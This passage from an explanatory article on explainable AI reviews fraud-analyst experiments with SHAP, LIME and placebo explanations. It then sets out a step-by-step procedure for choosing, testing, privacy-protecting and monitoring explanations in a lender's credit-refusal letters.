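| With irrelevant features | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

In the first experiment, analysts who saw the score seemed to do no better than guessing, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. SHAP added 16 seconds per payment, or about 44 hours over 10,000 payments. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

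The revenue measure matters because accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. But if all payments had the same value, she would lose about 13% of possible revenue, which is more than any loss in the table. The measure counts only the retailer's losses, so a lender that copied it would need to add the harm to reliable people it refuses.

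Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the earlier experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The results of the two experiments therefore differ less on explanations than on the score, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other. Several parts of the design changed at once, so nobody can say which change caused this difference.

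Both experiments had only three analysts, who always saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice or tiredness could therefore have affected the comparisons. Unlike at work, the analysts received no feedback, so they may have had too little chance to learn how to use the explanations. The experiments also used payments that the model was unsure about, for which its explanations may be least helpful.

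The retailer would have reached a different conclusion if it had relied on the analysts' opinions. The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME did not significantly improve their decisions. They rated the placebos as much poorer information, but decided about as well with them. In interviews, they asked for explanations they could easily check against the payment data, and for a record of how accurate past explanations had been.

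### A procedure for deployers

These lessons and the evidence on faithfulness, misreading and overreliance suggest the following procedure. The evidence supports the individual steps, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Name the reader and the action that the explanation should support.
2. Try an interpretable model.
3. Test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.
4. Compare methods, and record the reference and other settings.
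5. Test the explanation on people like its readers, against no explanation.
6. State its limits and the uncertainty of the prediction.
7. Give the affected person a way to contest the decision.
8. Protect private data.
9. Monitor the model and what people do with its explanations.
10. Withdraw explanations that do not help.

### Choosing a model and an explanation for the applicant

In the credit example, the reader of the explanation is the applicant with a late payment and high debt, who scored 60. She may want to contest the refusal or qualify later. The loan officer needs a different explanation, with its own tests. If the lender cannot name anything a reader would do with an explanation, it cannot test whether the explanation works.

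The lender's formula is already interpretable. If a vendor offers a gradient boosting model with 80 features instead, the lender should run both models on recent loans that neither saw in training, and count the defaults each would have prevented and the reliable borrowers each would have refused. The comparison must be fair to the simple model. Rudin criticises comparisons between a decision tree method from 1984 and a neural network from 2018, and recommends improving the features after seeing the first results.

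A compromise is to constrain the complex model so that, for example, more debt never lowers the risk score. The model would still have too many trees for anyone to follow, but the lender could truthfully tell every applicant that paying off debt would not raise her risk score if nothing else changed. Suppose the vendor's model turns out to be only slightly better than the lender's formula, and the lender keeps the formula.

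The lender still has to test its letters, because careless wording can make a true statement about a simple model false. The draft letter tells the applicant that she would have been approved with less debt. The model counts debt above £10,000 as high, and she owes £12,000, so if she paid off £1,500 she would still score 60 and be refused. The draft would pass a test that sets her debt to zero, so the lender should test the smallest change that the wording allows. It should then rewrite the sentence as "with debt of £10,000 or less, you would have scored 30, and we would have approved your application". Software can check such a claim in every letter before it goes out, which is safer than checking a sample.

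In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend checking an explanation's faithfulness and stability before testing it on people. To check stability, the lender could change the applicant's debt by £20 and see whether the reasons change. If the debt is near £10,000, they should change, because the decision does. At other debt levels, a change in the reasons would point to a fault in the explanation method.

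If the lender had chosen the vendor's model and wanted to list the main reasons for each refusal, the choice of explanation method would matter more. In the first fraud experiment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, but LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) narrow the choice in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* by measuring each method's faithfulness, stability and estimated computing cost. They discard a method if another beats it on at least one measure and matches it on the rest. They applied this to a model that classifies skin lesions, but have not yet tested the result with human experts.

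Whatever method remains, the lender should choose the reference before seeing which reasons each option produces, and use the same one for everybody. It should store the model version, method, reference and settings for each letter. A reviewer could then reproduce the letter years later and would notice if the lender had changed the reference after complaints rose.

### Testing the letter on people

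The lender cannot withhold reasons from real applicants where the law requires them, so it has to test the letter on volunteers who imagine that they are the applicant. One group gets a refusal without reasons, a second gets the draft letter, and a third gets a letter of the same length with irrelevant details. All three groups also get the applicant's bank statements, which show that she made a payment on time that the lender recorded as late. The lender asks the volunteers to find any mistake in the decision and to choose which of several changes would have led to approval. It should also ask a question that they cannot answer from the letter, such as whether paying off debt would make her more likely to repay.

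Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people think they understand and how well they actually understand. They suggest recording confidence for each question and looking at the answers one by one, because a total score can hide a misunderstanding that nearly everyone shares. The lender needs about 150 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct. It should include people who find financial letters difficult, because the average score can improve even if they learn nothing.

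A test for loan officers should look more like the second fraud experiment, with the real proportion of defaults, the option to refer a case, and a cost for each kind of mistake. The comparison group should see the score without an explanation. Officers should work through the conditions in a random mix rather than a fixed order, so that practice does not favour whichever comes last.

### What to send and what to keep private

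The letter should state that it explains the lender's score, not how to become better at repaying, and that the lender will assess any new application under the rules that apply at the time. It should not give a precise probability of default. To say that applicants who score 60 have a 30% chance of default, the lender needs to know that about 30 in every 100 of them default, but it refuses such applicants and has no recent outcomes for them.

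To contest the refusal, she needs the date of the late payment, the name of the company that reported it and the total debt the lender counted. She also needs to know where to send evidence. The person who receives it must have the authority to correct the record and change the decision. If the payment was on time, her score falls to 20 and the lender should approve the loan without making her apply again.

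Hall and colleagues warn that giving explanations along with predictions can make it easier for attackers to extract private data about people in the training records. They recommend that organisations try such attacks on their own systems. The lender should not use a real customer as the reference, or an average over so few people that a reader could work out someone's details. A website that lets applicants try out changes should check who they are and limit the number of attempts.

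### After the letters go out

Some loan applicants will read the letter, reduce their debt to £10,000 and apply again, much as the patient lost weight. The lender should compare their later defaults with those of borrowers who had low debt all along. If the first group defaults more often, low debt no longer predicts repayment as well as it did in the training data, and the lender needs to retrain the model or add features. It should not assume that these applicants cheated, since they did what the letter suggested.

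The lender should also track how many people contest a refusal and how many of them are right. A sudden increase in corrections to late-payment records may point to a fault at one company that reports them. A low number of complaints does not prove that the letters are accurate, because people who do not understand a letter rarely contest it. After any change to the model, the lender should rerun the automatic checks and tell officers what changed.

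The lender should decide before the trial what result would make it drop an explanation. If volunteers given the draft letter do no better than those given irrelevant details, the draft has failed, even if the volunteers liked it. The lender would still have to give applicants reasons, so it would need to write a better letter. It can more easily remove an explanation from loan officers' screens if the explanation slows them down without improving their decisions. Developers can keep the tool, since they may still need it to look for faults.
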